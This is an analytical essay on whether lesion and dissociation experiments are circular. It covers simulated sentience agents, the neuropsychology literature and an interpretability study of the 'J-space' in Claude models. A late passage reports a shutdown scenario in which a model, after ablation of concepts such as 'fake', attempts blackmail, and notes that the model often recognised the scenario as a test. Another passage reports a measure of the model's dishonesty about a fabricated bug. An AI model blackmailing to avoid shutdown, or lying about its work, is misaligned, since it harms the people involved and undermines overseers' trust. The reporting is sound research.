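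A component that never worked cannot be restored, but a researcher may be able to repair it. Chen and colleagues found that their agent's planner could solve only 1 of 36 test tasks. They predicted that fixing four defects would let it solve all of them. It solved 23, then all 36 after they fixed a fifth defect. They wrote the tasks themselves, so this result is better evidence that the planning code now works than that it is a good planner. The result also shows that their audit could distinguish a real algorithm with faulty connections from a module that lacks the algorithm its name implies.

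### Similar checks in other fields

Psychologists use manipulation checks for much the same purpose. To study how sadness affects spending, an experimenter might show people a sad film and then ask how sad they feel. If they feel no sadder than the control group, the experimenter can learn little about sadness from their spending. *"Rarely safe to assume"* (Ejelöv and Luke, 2020) examines how social psychologists use these checks.

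Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, warn that a check can itself alter the result. Asking people about their mood may make them think about it, which could strengthen or undo the effect of a film meant to change that mood. Hauser and colleagues consider pilot tests less problematic. Code that records an agent's internal signals can interfere too, for example by using up a random number the agent would otherwise have used. Interference is easier to check for in software, because the researcher can repeat the same run with the recording turned off and see whether the agent behaves identically.

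Programme evaluators worry about fidelity because a programme that nobody delivered can look ineffective. If a school adopts a new reading course but its teachers skip most of the lessons, an evaluator who looks only at test scores may conclude that the course doesn't work. A lesion switch that never reaches its target leads to the same mistake, so a fidelity check is just as important when a lesion has no effect as when it has a large one.

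Engineers who build simulations often distinguish verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. An implementation-fidelity check is a form of verification. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, use both words more strictly and argue that nobody can fully verify or validate a model of a natural system, because natural systems are open and researchers never know everything that affects them. They also point out that a program can match the exact solution of its equations even if neither matches reality.

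A testbed is far easier to verify than a model of groundwater or climate, because its author can inspect every input and every line of code. But it is no easier to validate, because validating Sanyal's loop as a model of animal sensation would require comparing it with measurements from animals, and no test of the program can replace those measurements.

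## What does a dissociation across variants add, and can it be built in too?

Sanyal relies more on the other half of his reply to the circularity objection, which compares variants. Plain Ipsundrum has the loop, but only Ipsundrum+affect kept looking around, stuck to a scenic route and, in a third assay, stayed cautious after touching a hazard. This dissociation seems to escape the objection because nobody defined looking around or caution in terms of the loop.

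### The three assays

In the play assay, Sanyal ran each agent for 200 steps in a grid of uniform texture, with a novelty bonus but no reward. He counted scan events, meaning two or more turns on the spot within three steps. Ipsundrum+affect averaged 31.4, and the other variants about 0.9. Its turning wasn't random, since its actions were more predictable than a random agent's (an entropy of 1.29 against 1.99) and it didn't linger as long in one place.

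All three variants saw about the same number of viewpoints, 136 to 140. A viewpoint is a location plus a heading, so an agent can collect several without moving, and similar totals don't mean that the agents covered similar amounts of ground.

The route-choice assay is about what Humphrey calls qualiaphilia, a liking for sensation for its own sake. Two equally safe lanes lead to the same goal, one with varied scenery and one dull. Because the agents get a bonus for novelty, they might enter the scenic lane only because it is new. Sanyal therefore made one lane or the other familiar beforehand and measured how much this changed their choices:

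$$\Delta = P(\text{scenic} \mid \text{dull lane familiar}) - P(\text{scenic} \mid \text{scenic lane familiar})$$

An agent that always took the newer lane would score 1, and an agent that ignored novelty would score 0.

The caution measure comes from the pain-tail assay, which also gave the areas of 0.24 and 0.15 for the lingering signal. After the forced contact with a hazard, the agent sits in a safe cell for 200 steps while the program records which action it plans at each step. Planned turns count as caution. The caution ends at the first five-step stretch in which turns make up less than 20% of the plans, which means a stretch with no turns, since one in five is exactly 20%.

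| Marker | ReCoN | Ipsundrum | Ipsundrum+affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingering signal (area above baseline) | about 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Scan events in 200 steps | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | 31.4 (25.8 to 38.2) |
| Sensitivity of route choice to novelty | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) |
| Caution after pain, in steps | 5 | 5 | about 90 (52 to 128) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The scanning gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the caution gap is also clear, but the route-choice gap is not clear. The interval for the variants without affect includes zero, so the data do not establish that those agents respond to novelty. It also contains the whole interval for Ipsundrum+affect. Overlap doesn't prove that the two values are the same, but a rough calculation that treats their errors as independent puts the difference at 0.06, with a range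 of about −0.03 to 0.15, which also includes zero. Sanyal calls this a "novelty dissociation", but the results from 20 seeds do not support that claim.

### Why persistence without caution looks like a fair test

In the lesion experiment, Sanyal measured the signal that the loop feeds, so cutting the loop had to change the measurement. The marker for caution, by contrast, counts planned turns, and turning doesn't appear in the loop's equations.

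It seems the null result could also have gone the other way. Sanyal describes the sensor's signal, $N^s$, as a cost in the agent's planning, so an agent whose signal stayed high after pain might have kept avoiding forward moves until the signal faded. If plain Ipsundrum had done that, Sanyal would have had to report that persistence alone was enough for caution. By the standard of severe testing, the null result should therefore count for more than the lesion.

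Whether it really was at risk depends on the rule that turns internal signals into actions, which the loop equations don't specify.

### What goes into an action's score

Sanyal publishes the formula that the planner uses to score each action. In Ipsundrum+affect, the part that concerns the agent's internal state is

$$2.0\,N^v - 1.2\,N^a - 0.8\,N^s - 0.4\,D$$

where $N^v$ is predicted valence, $N^a$ is predicted arousal, and $D$ is the predicted distance between the body budget and its target. The four numbers are the weights. This agent therefore prefers actions that it expects to raise valence, lower arousal, reduce the sensor's signal and bring the budget closer to its target.

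The rest of the score covers expected changes in sensory input, novelty, progress towards a goal, hazards and a penalty for moving. It also includes a caution penalty, which makes forward moves less attractive as arousal rises. Sanyal added this "to link high arousal to avoidance".

Adding affect to Ipsundrum changes several things at once. The agent gains valence, arousal and a budget, its score includes them, and the penalty now applies to its forward moves. It also keeps pleasant sensory input, which the program replaces with zero in the variants without affect. The affect layer can also adjust the loop's strength. If Ipsundrum+affect behaves differently from Ipsundrum, any of these changes could be the reason.

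### Could the lingering signal have changed a plan?

Plain Ipsundrum's lack of caution is built in if $w_s$, the weight on the persistent signal, is zero, because the signal then cannot influence any choice. Sanyal gives the weights for Ipsundrum+affect and says that all four are zero in ReCoN, but gives none for plain Ipsundrum. Anyone with his repository could check by printing the weights that the program passes to the scoring function for this variant.

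The weight does not seem to be zero. Sanyal says he removes pleasant input from the two variants without affect so that they can represent costs without getting a built-in benefit from pleasantness. ReCoN's score does not include the signal, so this precaution would be pointless unless the other variant's score included it.

The other clue comes from his navigation tests in a grid with hazards, where plain Ipsundrum touched 2.45 hazards on average and ReCoN touched 14.30, with intervals that are far apart. If the weights were zero in both, the published formula would give the two agents the same scores, and they should have behaved alike. The gap makes sense if Ipsundrum's score penalizes a predicted rise in its signal. The gap would then be partly an effect of scoring, since ReCoN also has a sensor but its score doesn't use it. Crediting the loop with the safer navigation would require giving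 ReCoN the same weight.

But even a nonzero weight would not have put the caution result at risk. With a linear response, the predicted signal after action $a$ is

$$N^s(a) = I(a) + \pi E + b$$

where $I(a)$ is the sensory evidence the agent expects from that action, and $\pi E$ and $b$ are the leftover feedback and the bias, as before. The agent only compares actions, and when it compares $a$ with $a'$, the leftover feedback cancels:

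$$w_s\,[N^s(a) - N^s(a')] = w_s\,[I(a) - I(a')]$$

Suppose pain has left a trace of 0.05 in the signal. With a weight of −0.8, the trace lowers the scores for turning and moving forward by 0.04 each, so their ranking stays the same. Planning several steps ahead doesn't change this, because the old trace fades in the same way whatever the agent does next.

This calculation, which is not Sanyal's, assumes that no value reaches the limits of 0 or 1, that the loop's strength is fixed, and that the optional fatigue and normalisation terms are off. The lesion figures fit a linear response away from those limits. Under these conditions, the persistent signal could not have made plain Ipsundrum cautious, whatever the weight. A stronger loop would not have changed that until the signal reached its ceiling.

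Sanyal concludes that persistence produces caution only if the controller uses internal variables in the right way. The equations support this conclusion more firmly than the experiment does, because they also cover loop strengths he didn't try. But the experiment was not a test that persistence could have passed.

### Caution in the affect agent

The caution penalty largely determines the result on the other side of the comparison. Contact with a hazard raises arousal, which increases the penalty on forward moves, so the agent turns instead, and turning is the marker for caution. A reader who knew this could have predicted that Ipsundrum+affect would show more caution than the other variants, though not for how long.

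The average of 90 steps is also odd, because few agents may have been cautious for close to that long. With 20 seeds, an interval of 52 to 128 implies a standard deviation of about 87 steps across runs. If durations can only lie between 5 and 200 and average 90, the standard deviation can't exceed about 97, which it reaches only when every run scores either 5 or 200. So most runs were probably near one extreme or the other, meaning that some agents stopped turning at once and others were still turning when the recording ended.

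An agent that turns for as long as anyone watches may not be reacting to pain. Ipsundrum+affect also turned on the spot a great deal in the play assay, where nothing had hurt it. A control run would put the agent in the same safe cell without the contact and record its plans in the same way. Sanyal reports no such run, so part of the "lingering" caution could just be how this agent behaves when it sits still. (The play assay had the novelty bonus switched on, which may account for some of the turning there.)

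If the caution does come from the pain, the loop probably doesn't sustain it. The lingering signal in Ipsundrum+affect averages less than 0.001 per step over the 200 steps, on a sensor that runs from 0 to 1. The body budget is a better candidate because it may recover slowly after the hazard depletes it.

The score of 5 for the other variants is probably the lowest the measure can give, since a five-step stretch can't end before step 5. A score this low shows that no turning occurred in the first five plans, but not whether one variant came closer to turning than the other.

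### Scanning and route choice

The scoring rule determined less of the scanning result. In a uniform grid with no hazards, the predicted signal should be about the same for every action, so the rule should not make plain Ipsundrum scan more than ReCoN. For Ipsundrum+affect, the caution penalty again favours turning, and two turns close together count as a scan event. But whether the penalty matters during play depends on how aroused the agent is when nothing is happening. The only published hint is from the route-choice assay, where predicted arousal was 0.24 even for the pleasant lane, so arousal probably doesn't fall to zero.

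Of the three behaviours, scanning has the best claim to be a finding, because nobody could have predicted 31.4 scan events without running the program. The agent might have turned only occasionally, or got stuck spinning in one cell, though Sanyal's checks on randomness and lingering could have detected the spinning. Running the play assay again without the caution penalty would show how much of the scanning comes directly from that penalty.

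Route choice is the most heavily built in. Pleasant scenery enters the program as negative sensory evidence, which replenishes the body budget. A fuller budget raises valence and lowers arousal, and both changes raise the score. Sanyal found that, at the fork, Ipsundrum+affect predicted a valence of 0.91 for the scenic lane and 0.88 for the dull one, with arousal of 0.24 and 0.32. Multiplying the differences by the weights gives the scenic lane an advantage of 0.06 from valence and about 0.10 from arousal. The preference holds as long as the novelty bonus is too small to overcome that advantage.

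In the variants without affect, the program sets the pleasant evidence to zero, so the scenery can't make the lane attractive through the sensor's signal. Sanyal calls the preference "value-shaped" and says it reflects affect coupling, not a taste for rich sensation as such.

However, the variants without affect scored 0.07, so their choices were almost as stable as those of Ipsundrum+affect. If novelty were the only difference between the lanes for these variants, they should nearly always have taken the newer one and scored close to 1, so something else must have influenced their choices. It might have been the term for expected sensory change, if the program calculates that term before it removes the pleasant input. Sanyal reports that a bias towards one side doesn't explain the results.

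### The variant that is missing

Two components that can each be present or absent give four possible agents, and Sanyal tested three.

| | No affect | Affect |
|---|---|---|
| **No loop** | ReCoN | not tested |
| **Loop** | Ipsundrum | Ipsundrum+affect |

The bottom row shows that adding affect to an agent with a loop brings scanning and caution. Neither row nor column shows whether the loop contributes to this effect. If an agent with affect and no loop also produced about 31 scan events, the loop would be irrelevant to scanning. If it produced 0.9, scanning would need both components. An intermediate value is also possible, as is a value above 31, which would mean that the loop reduces scanning. The published data fit all of these outcomes.

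The gap matters because Sanyal took both the loop and the idea of looking for qualiaphilia and play from Humphrey's theory. If affect alone is enough to produce the behaviours that resemble Humphrey's predictions, those behaviours do not depend on the mechanism he thinks explains sentience.

The published description suggests they would mostly survive without the loop. The body budget depends directly on sensory evidence, and valence and arousal depend on the budget, so none of them needs the feedback. This is a prediction, however, and the affect layer might interact with the loop in ways the description leaves out.

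Sanyal could test this with his existing code by applying his lesion to Ipsundrum+affect from the first step, which would create the missing agent. His lesion assay included a very similar one, an affect agent that lost its loop at step 3, but he reported only its signal, not its behavior.

Without a variant that has affect but no loop, Sanyal can conclude only that affect was necessary for these behaviours in an agent that also had a loop, not that affect was sufficient or that the loop contributed.

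### What neuropsychologists ask of a dissociation

Neuropsychologists have argued about such inferences for seventy years. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the double dissociation to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked for one in 1955. He reasoned that temporal lobe damage that impairs sight but spares touch might only show that sight is easier to disrupt.

Tim Shallice showed in 1988 that opposite patterns are not always enough to establish separate systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system handles both naming and spelling. Mild damage leaves one patient at 95% on naming and 70% on spelling, and severe damage leaves another at 5% and 20%. Each patient is better at a different task, but they differ only in how much of the same system they have lost. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. His safeguard, as Davies explains it, is to compare the patients with each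 other as well. Each must do better than the other on one of the tasks, and here the second patient is worse at both.

A still stronger pattern is the reversed association, in which two measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. Kadlec and van Rooij credit John Dunn and Kim Kirsner with showing in 1988 that this pattern is enough to infer at least two underlying processes. Dunn and Kirsner returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (*Cortex*, 2003).

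Sanyal's figures meet this strict condition. From ReCoN to Ipsundrum+affect, the lingering signal and the caution both rise. From Ipsundrum+affect to plain Ipsundrum, the signal rises again, from 0.15 to 0.24, but the caution falls from 90 steps to 5. The pattern is uncertain, because an error in the baseline may account for the difference between 0.15 and 0.24. By the best rule in the literature, the agents contain at least two processes, but we already knew that because Sanyal wrote the loop and the affect layer as separate pieces of code.

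### Critics of double dissociation, and a defence

In *What do double dissociations prove?*, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001) object that researchers who look for dissociations already assume that the mind consists of modules. They add that nobody has settled how pure a case must be to count. Researchers who defend rival lists of modules therefore keep looking for purer cases, and the lists grow.

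In a testbed, the assumption is true because the author built the system to satisfy it. This answers the objection that Sanyal's modules may not exist, but it also means his dissociations can't be evidence for them.

Other critics have produced double dissociations in systems that lack the modules one would infer. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a reading network that settles into a word's meaning, of the kind he had developed with Shallice. He sought to explain why one patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. One would naturally infer a module for each kind of word from these scores.

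Plaut's network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, and every connection helped to process both. Removing 20% of the connections that lead in from spelling harmed abstract words more than concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections that refine a rough first estimate of the meaning harmed concrete words more, because their richer meanings rely more on the refinement.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so opposite effects are no surprise, whether or not one calls the sets modules. He is more worried about network size, because in a small network a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself. Random damage then produces convincing double dissociations that vanish in larger networks. Avoiding them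 may take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task needs. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, similarly explain the apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve, the extreme cases to expect when performance varies.

A critic can also start from a device whose layout is known. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a systematic series of lesions to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives an everyday example in which one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be wrong to conclude from this that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

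Davies accepts that double dissociations don't prove that modules exist, and replies that careful neuropsychologists never thought they did. They infer the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do, and a new model that explains a dissociation differently gives them another explanation to weigh. On this view, a dissociation is valuable when it shifts support from one theory to another.

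His example is the patient KF. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. KF could repeat only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. The finding moved psychologists towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

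KF's case contradicted something that informed people believed, but it's hard to think of anyone who, having seen Sanyal's scoring rule, would have said that an agent with persistence and no caution was impossible. This difference doesn't depend on how many dissociations there are or how cleanly they cross.

### Built-in counterexamples

A dissociation can still be useful if it was built in, because it can refute a general claim. Suppose someone claims that every accurate clock ticks. A clockmaker can refute this by deliberately building an accurate clock that is silent, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all clocks.

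Sanyal concludes that persistence "does not automatically entail" scanning or a stable preference. Plain Ipsundrum is a sound counterexample to the view that any lasting feedback loop must come with such behaviour. Chater makes a similar allowance for brain damage, where he thinks even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model can't reproduce it.

How much the counterexample matters depends on who holds the general claim. Humphrey doesn't hold it, at least not about a loop like this one, which returns about a fifth of its signal and can't sustain itself. People may more often make the opposite inference, and take an agent's pausing, looking around and preferring the scenic route as a sign of some inner life. Ipsundrum+affect does all three because of a few weights and a penalty, and Sanyal himself concludes that design choices can easily produce behaviour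 that looks like an indicator.

In his follow-up on helping, Sanyal deals with a built-in null result more directly. An agent has food, and its partner is short of energy. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one tests all four combinations of two factors, whether the agent has access to the partner's energy level and whether the partner's shortfall adds to the agent's own distress. Agents with only access ate the food, as did agents with neither. Agents whose distress rose with the partner's shortfall passed the food on, whether or not they also had separate access to the partner's energy level.

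Sanyal points out that without the coupling there is no path from the partner's state to the agent's score. He therefore claims only that access alone has no effect in this controller, not that observing another's need can never lead to help.

His more informative result came from varying the coupling strength and the energy cost of living. When energy costs were low, agents fetched food and carried it across a corridor to the partner at every coupling strength he tried from 0.25 to 1. At medium and high costs they never helped, even at full coupling strength. The partner's distress still affected the agent's score in these cases, so the wiring alone did not determine whether the agent would help.

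## Does the objection apply to mechanisms found in trained language models?

Developers choose a large language model's architecture but do not write its mechanisms by hand. The mechanisms form during training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. A researcher who wants to lesion a mechanism has to find it first and cannot learn what it does from the code. Unlike Sanyal, the developers have not written equations that guarantee the lesion's result.

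The search for a mechanism can bring the guarantee back, though. Suppose a visitor flips switches in a house until one turns off the kitchen light, labels it "the kitchen switch", and then reports that the kitchen light depends on it. The visitor didn't wire the house, but the report is still circular, because they found the switch by its effect on the light. If the same switch also silences the doorbell, they have learned something, because they didn't use the doorbell to find the switch.

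### One architecture, several computations

He and Wu's small language model falls between a testbed and a large language model, because they chose which modules could exchange messages but the modules learned in training what to do with those messages. When He and Wu replaced a message with one from another input, their four main models gave the answer that combines the new message with the receiving module's own memory in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when they left the message unchanged.

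The architecture allowed this result without requiring it. He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. In both, one module could read all the facts and send a message to a second module, which gave the answer. For one model, they scrambled the second module's records during training, so the first module had to work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 test questions right, and both failed with the workspace off. In another design, a single module read every record, and the workspace was available but unnecessary.

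| Model | Workspace off | Message replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Answering module's records scrambled in training | fails | passes on a finished answer (511 of 512) |
| Same design, records left intact | fails | combines message with memory (512 of 512) |
| One module reads all records | 2,017 of 2,048 still correct | no answer changes (0 of 2,048) |

The lesion had the same effect on the first two models, although they were doing different things. It showed that something essential passed through the workspace, but not which module performed the computation.

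In the third design, switching the workspace off caused 31 errors, while replacing its contents with those from another input changed no answers. The modules were evidently not using the contents, so the errors probably arose because zeros were an unfamiliar input. Performance can therefore decline slightly after a lesion even when the system was not using what the researcher removed.

He and Wu also tried their test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. The model had to generate a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They knew where to intervene because their own prompt had created the two steps, but nobody has that knowledge for most of what a large model does.

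### How Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a language model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does. They did not know in advance where in the model to find them. The researchers work at Anthropic and mainly studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

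A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the activation, which every layer of the network reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, $W_U$, turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model is more likely to produce a token next if its score is higher.

To find out what an activation in a middle layer disposes the model to say, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to it would alter the last layer, both at the same token and at every later one. Mathematicians call a matrix of such responses a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

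$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The averaging is meant to remove effects peculiar to one context and leave a general disposition. Multiplying $W_U$ by $J_\ell$ gives one vector, $v_w$, for each token $w$. The product $v_w \cdot h$ estimates how strongly an activation $h$ disposes the model to say $w$, now or later. Ranking all tokens by this score gives a readout called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

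For example, when Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from its middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Only about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding together a small number of them, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The readouts make sense only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

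### Saying the word was part of the definition

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens vectors through their effect on what the model says, and they accept that some link with verbal report is expected "by construction". The definition shows how strong that expectation is. If a researcher adds $\alpha$ times $v_w$ to an activation, the score for $w$ changes by

$$v_w \cdot (h + \alpha v_w) - v_w \cdot h = \alpha \lVert v_w \rVert^2$$

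which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is. Removing everything in the activation that lies along $v_w$ makes the score exactly zero. For small changes, and on average across contexts, adding a word's vector has to make the word likelier, and removing an active one has to make it less likely.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials, which is the kind of effect the vectors' labels would predict.

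A follow-up experiment is less independent than it looks. The researchers used a different method to obtain a vector for each concept, asking the model to talk about the concept and recording its activation. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size along the remainder.

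But splitting the vector leaves a remainder almost at right angles to the selected J-lens vectors, so its score for the corresponding words is close to zero. If the concept's own word is among them, the definition already implies that the remainder will have little effect. The experiment mainly confirms that a disposition averaged over a thousand prompts also holds in individual prompts.

The definition left the timing of a report more open. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model did not say "lightning" in its reply until it reported the thought. A vector that made it say the word immediately would have fitted the definition equally well.

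Removing a word's vector can even make the word more likely. Anthropic invited three commentaries on the study, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that two of the commentators inspired. The model reads a passage that implies France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then has to name either the implied country or a different one.

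Removing the "France" vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as the definition predicts. Removing it from earlier layers had little effect when the model was supposed to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to name the country when it was supposed not to. The model apparently needed the early representation to avoid saying the word.

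### Multi-step reasoning was not

The definition concerns which words the model may say, and implies nothing about how many legs it will say an animal has. In the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

This test is much like He and Wu's. If the change had no effect, the model would still answer 8. If the new vector did only what its definition requires, the model would become more likely to say "ant". The answer 6 makes sense if later layers take the animal from the J-space and use it to retrieve the number of legs. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, the swap made the predicted answer the model's top choice on 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

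The vector for "ant" might already contain a trace of "six", in which case the swap would simply insert the answer. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which is hard to explain if both swaps worked by inserting the answer.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a similar explanation in his commentary. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely. He replicated the study's core claims on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer were about equally effective,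 so the model may sometimes take this shortcut.

Another experiment split a representation in two, this time that of the unspoken intermediate step. The researchers found this representation without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. This result doesn't follow from the definition, because a remainder that cannot make the model say "spider" might still have determined the number of legs, especially since it held about 85–90% of the variance.

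One ablation produced a loss of each kind. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario".

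Statements that the scenario was a test fell to 3%, which is close to what we would expect from the definition after removing the words for saying so. The model also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which does not follow from the definition. The researchers had chosen words that appeared in the readouts for the same prompts, but did not choose them for their effect on blackmail.

### What survived the larger ablation

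Gurnee and colleagues also tried to suppress the J-space as a whole. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in an activation, so removing all of them could leave nothing. Instead, at each token and across a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active vectors. They spared vectors for words among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning rather than the final step of producing the answer.

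The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while disturbing the prediction of ordinary text much less. The exception for likely outputs probably limited the effect on ordinary text, since it protected the words the model was about to predict. But accuracy on the two-step questions collapsed despite the same protection, so the contrast between the two tasks is informative.

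On fourteen tasks, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and copy answers from a passage. It did much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that more automatic processing does not require it.

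Another explanation is that the ablation mostly interferes with choosing words. The tasks the model could still do often need only a letter, a label or a copied phrase, while many of the others require it to compose an answer. The exception covers likely next words, but perhaps not words planned for later in a sentence. Performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but was unaffected on multiple-choice questions about facts, which fits this explanation.

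The results on school mathematics problems are harder to explain this way. The ablation impaired the model less when it wrote out its working than when it gave the answer directly, even though writing out the working takes far more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps substituted for the J-space, since the model could read them back instead of holding them internally.

Their account has its own circularity. They propose that one could define a process as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. On that definition, no experiment could find that removing the J-space disrupts an automatic process. They also say they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. A researcher could avoid the circularity by having other people classify the tasks before anyone runs the ablation.

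The paired experiments rely less on this classification because they use the same information for different tasks. After reading a Spanish passage, the model had to name the passage's language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author, but still continued the passage in Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

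The definition explains why the named language changed, but not why the author changed or why the model continued in Spanish. But the swap left the passage unchanged, so the model may have continued in Spanish because it could still use the Spanish words directly.

A second paired experiment covered every token, including those in the passage. The model either continued a text with lines of a fixed width or reported how many characters a line contained. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed one reported count from 46 to 65, but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

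This null result is unsurprising, because the J-lens showed almost no numbers when the model was just continuing the text. A swap exchanges the strengths of two vectors, so it changes almost nothing if both strengths are near zero. It is more interesting that the model could break lines in the right place when the count was absent from the readout.

### Was the finding predictable?

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard the study as a landmark in consciousness research. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain-based version of global workspace theory, so they have a stake in the result. They acknowledge that reportability is "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". They are impressed that the same representations turned out to be available for reasoning, and that suppressing them impaired flexible tasks but left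 most basic abilities intact.

Dehaene and Naccache asked for further tests, including one based on learning across a delay. Anthropic's version gives the model word sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of words between them. For example, "river" always comes last when "violin" comes first. According to Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, preliminary results show that ablating the J-space impairs the model's prediction when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. Difficulty in producing "river" cannot explain this, because the model has to produce it in both cases. The test is also more convincing because people outside Anthropic proposed the idea before anyone had the result.

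Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long come closest to raising the circularity objection in their commentary. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors have an unusually wide influence on later parts of the network, which they interpret as a sign of broadcasting. In part of the workspace band, the next processing block amplifies these vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. The commentators reply that we should expect the J-lens to find influential vectors, even if each exerts its influence in a different way. A change can affect the model's words only by passing through later layers, so vectors that don't affect those layers would score poorly.

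They don't think this makes the main finding trivial, because nobody could have predicted the whole set of effects from the method. They see strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but are not convinced that these form a single stream, let alone the workspace that the theory describes. They are unsure whether one mechanism or many produced the effects, and more ablations of the J-space as a whole would not settle this.

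The commentators disagree about how surprising the result was. Butlin and his co-authors did not expect it, but Nanda already suspected that models had some kind of working memory, because a model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. He was more surprised that a method based on output words could find it. His argument for a working memory gives reason to expect that some lesion would disrupt multi-step reasoning, but not that removing these particular vectors would.

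### Would removing anything else have done the same?

Almost any large disturbance can damage a network, so a negative control applies an equally large disturbance to something that should not matter. Gurnee and colleagues used one when they asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Ablating the J-space made the descriptions much more mechanical, while equally large disturbances in other directions left them nearly unchanged.

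Random directions are a fairly weak control here. Later layers amplify J-lens vectors much more strongly than random ones, so changes along J-lens vectors might do more damage regardless of what they represent. Swaps avoid much of this problem because general damage would not turn an 8 into a 6. Ablating J-lens vectors for words unrelated to the task would also be a closer comparison.

The researchers used a closer control for the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They picked the 1% of heads in the relevant layers whose weights seemed best suited to passing on J-space content, without using the behaviour they later tested. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

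Another option is to apply the same lesion to a model that lacks its target, much as Sanyal did with ReCoN. In one study, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. Its dishonesty score on a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though it wasn't asked to reflect during the test. Ablating 176 vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In the model without this training, the same ablation left the score at 0.25.

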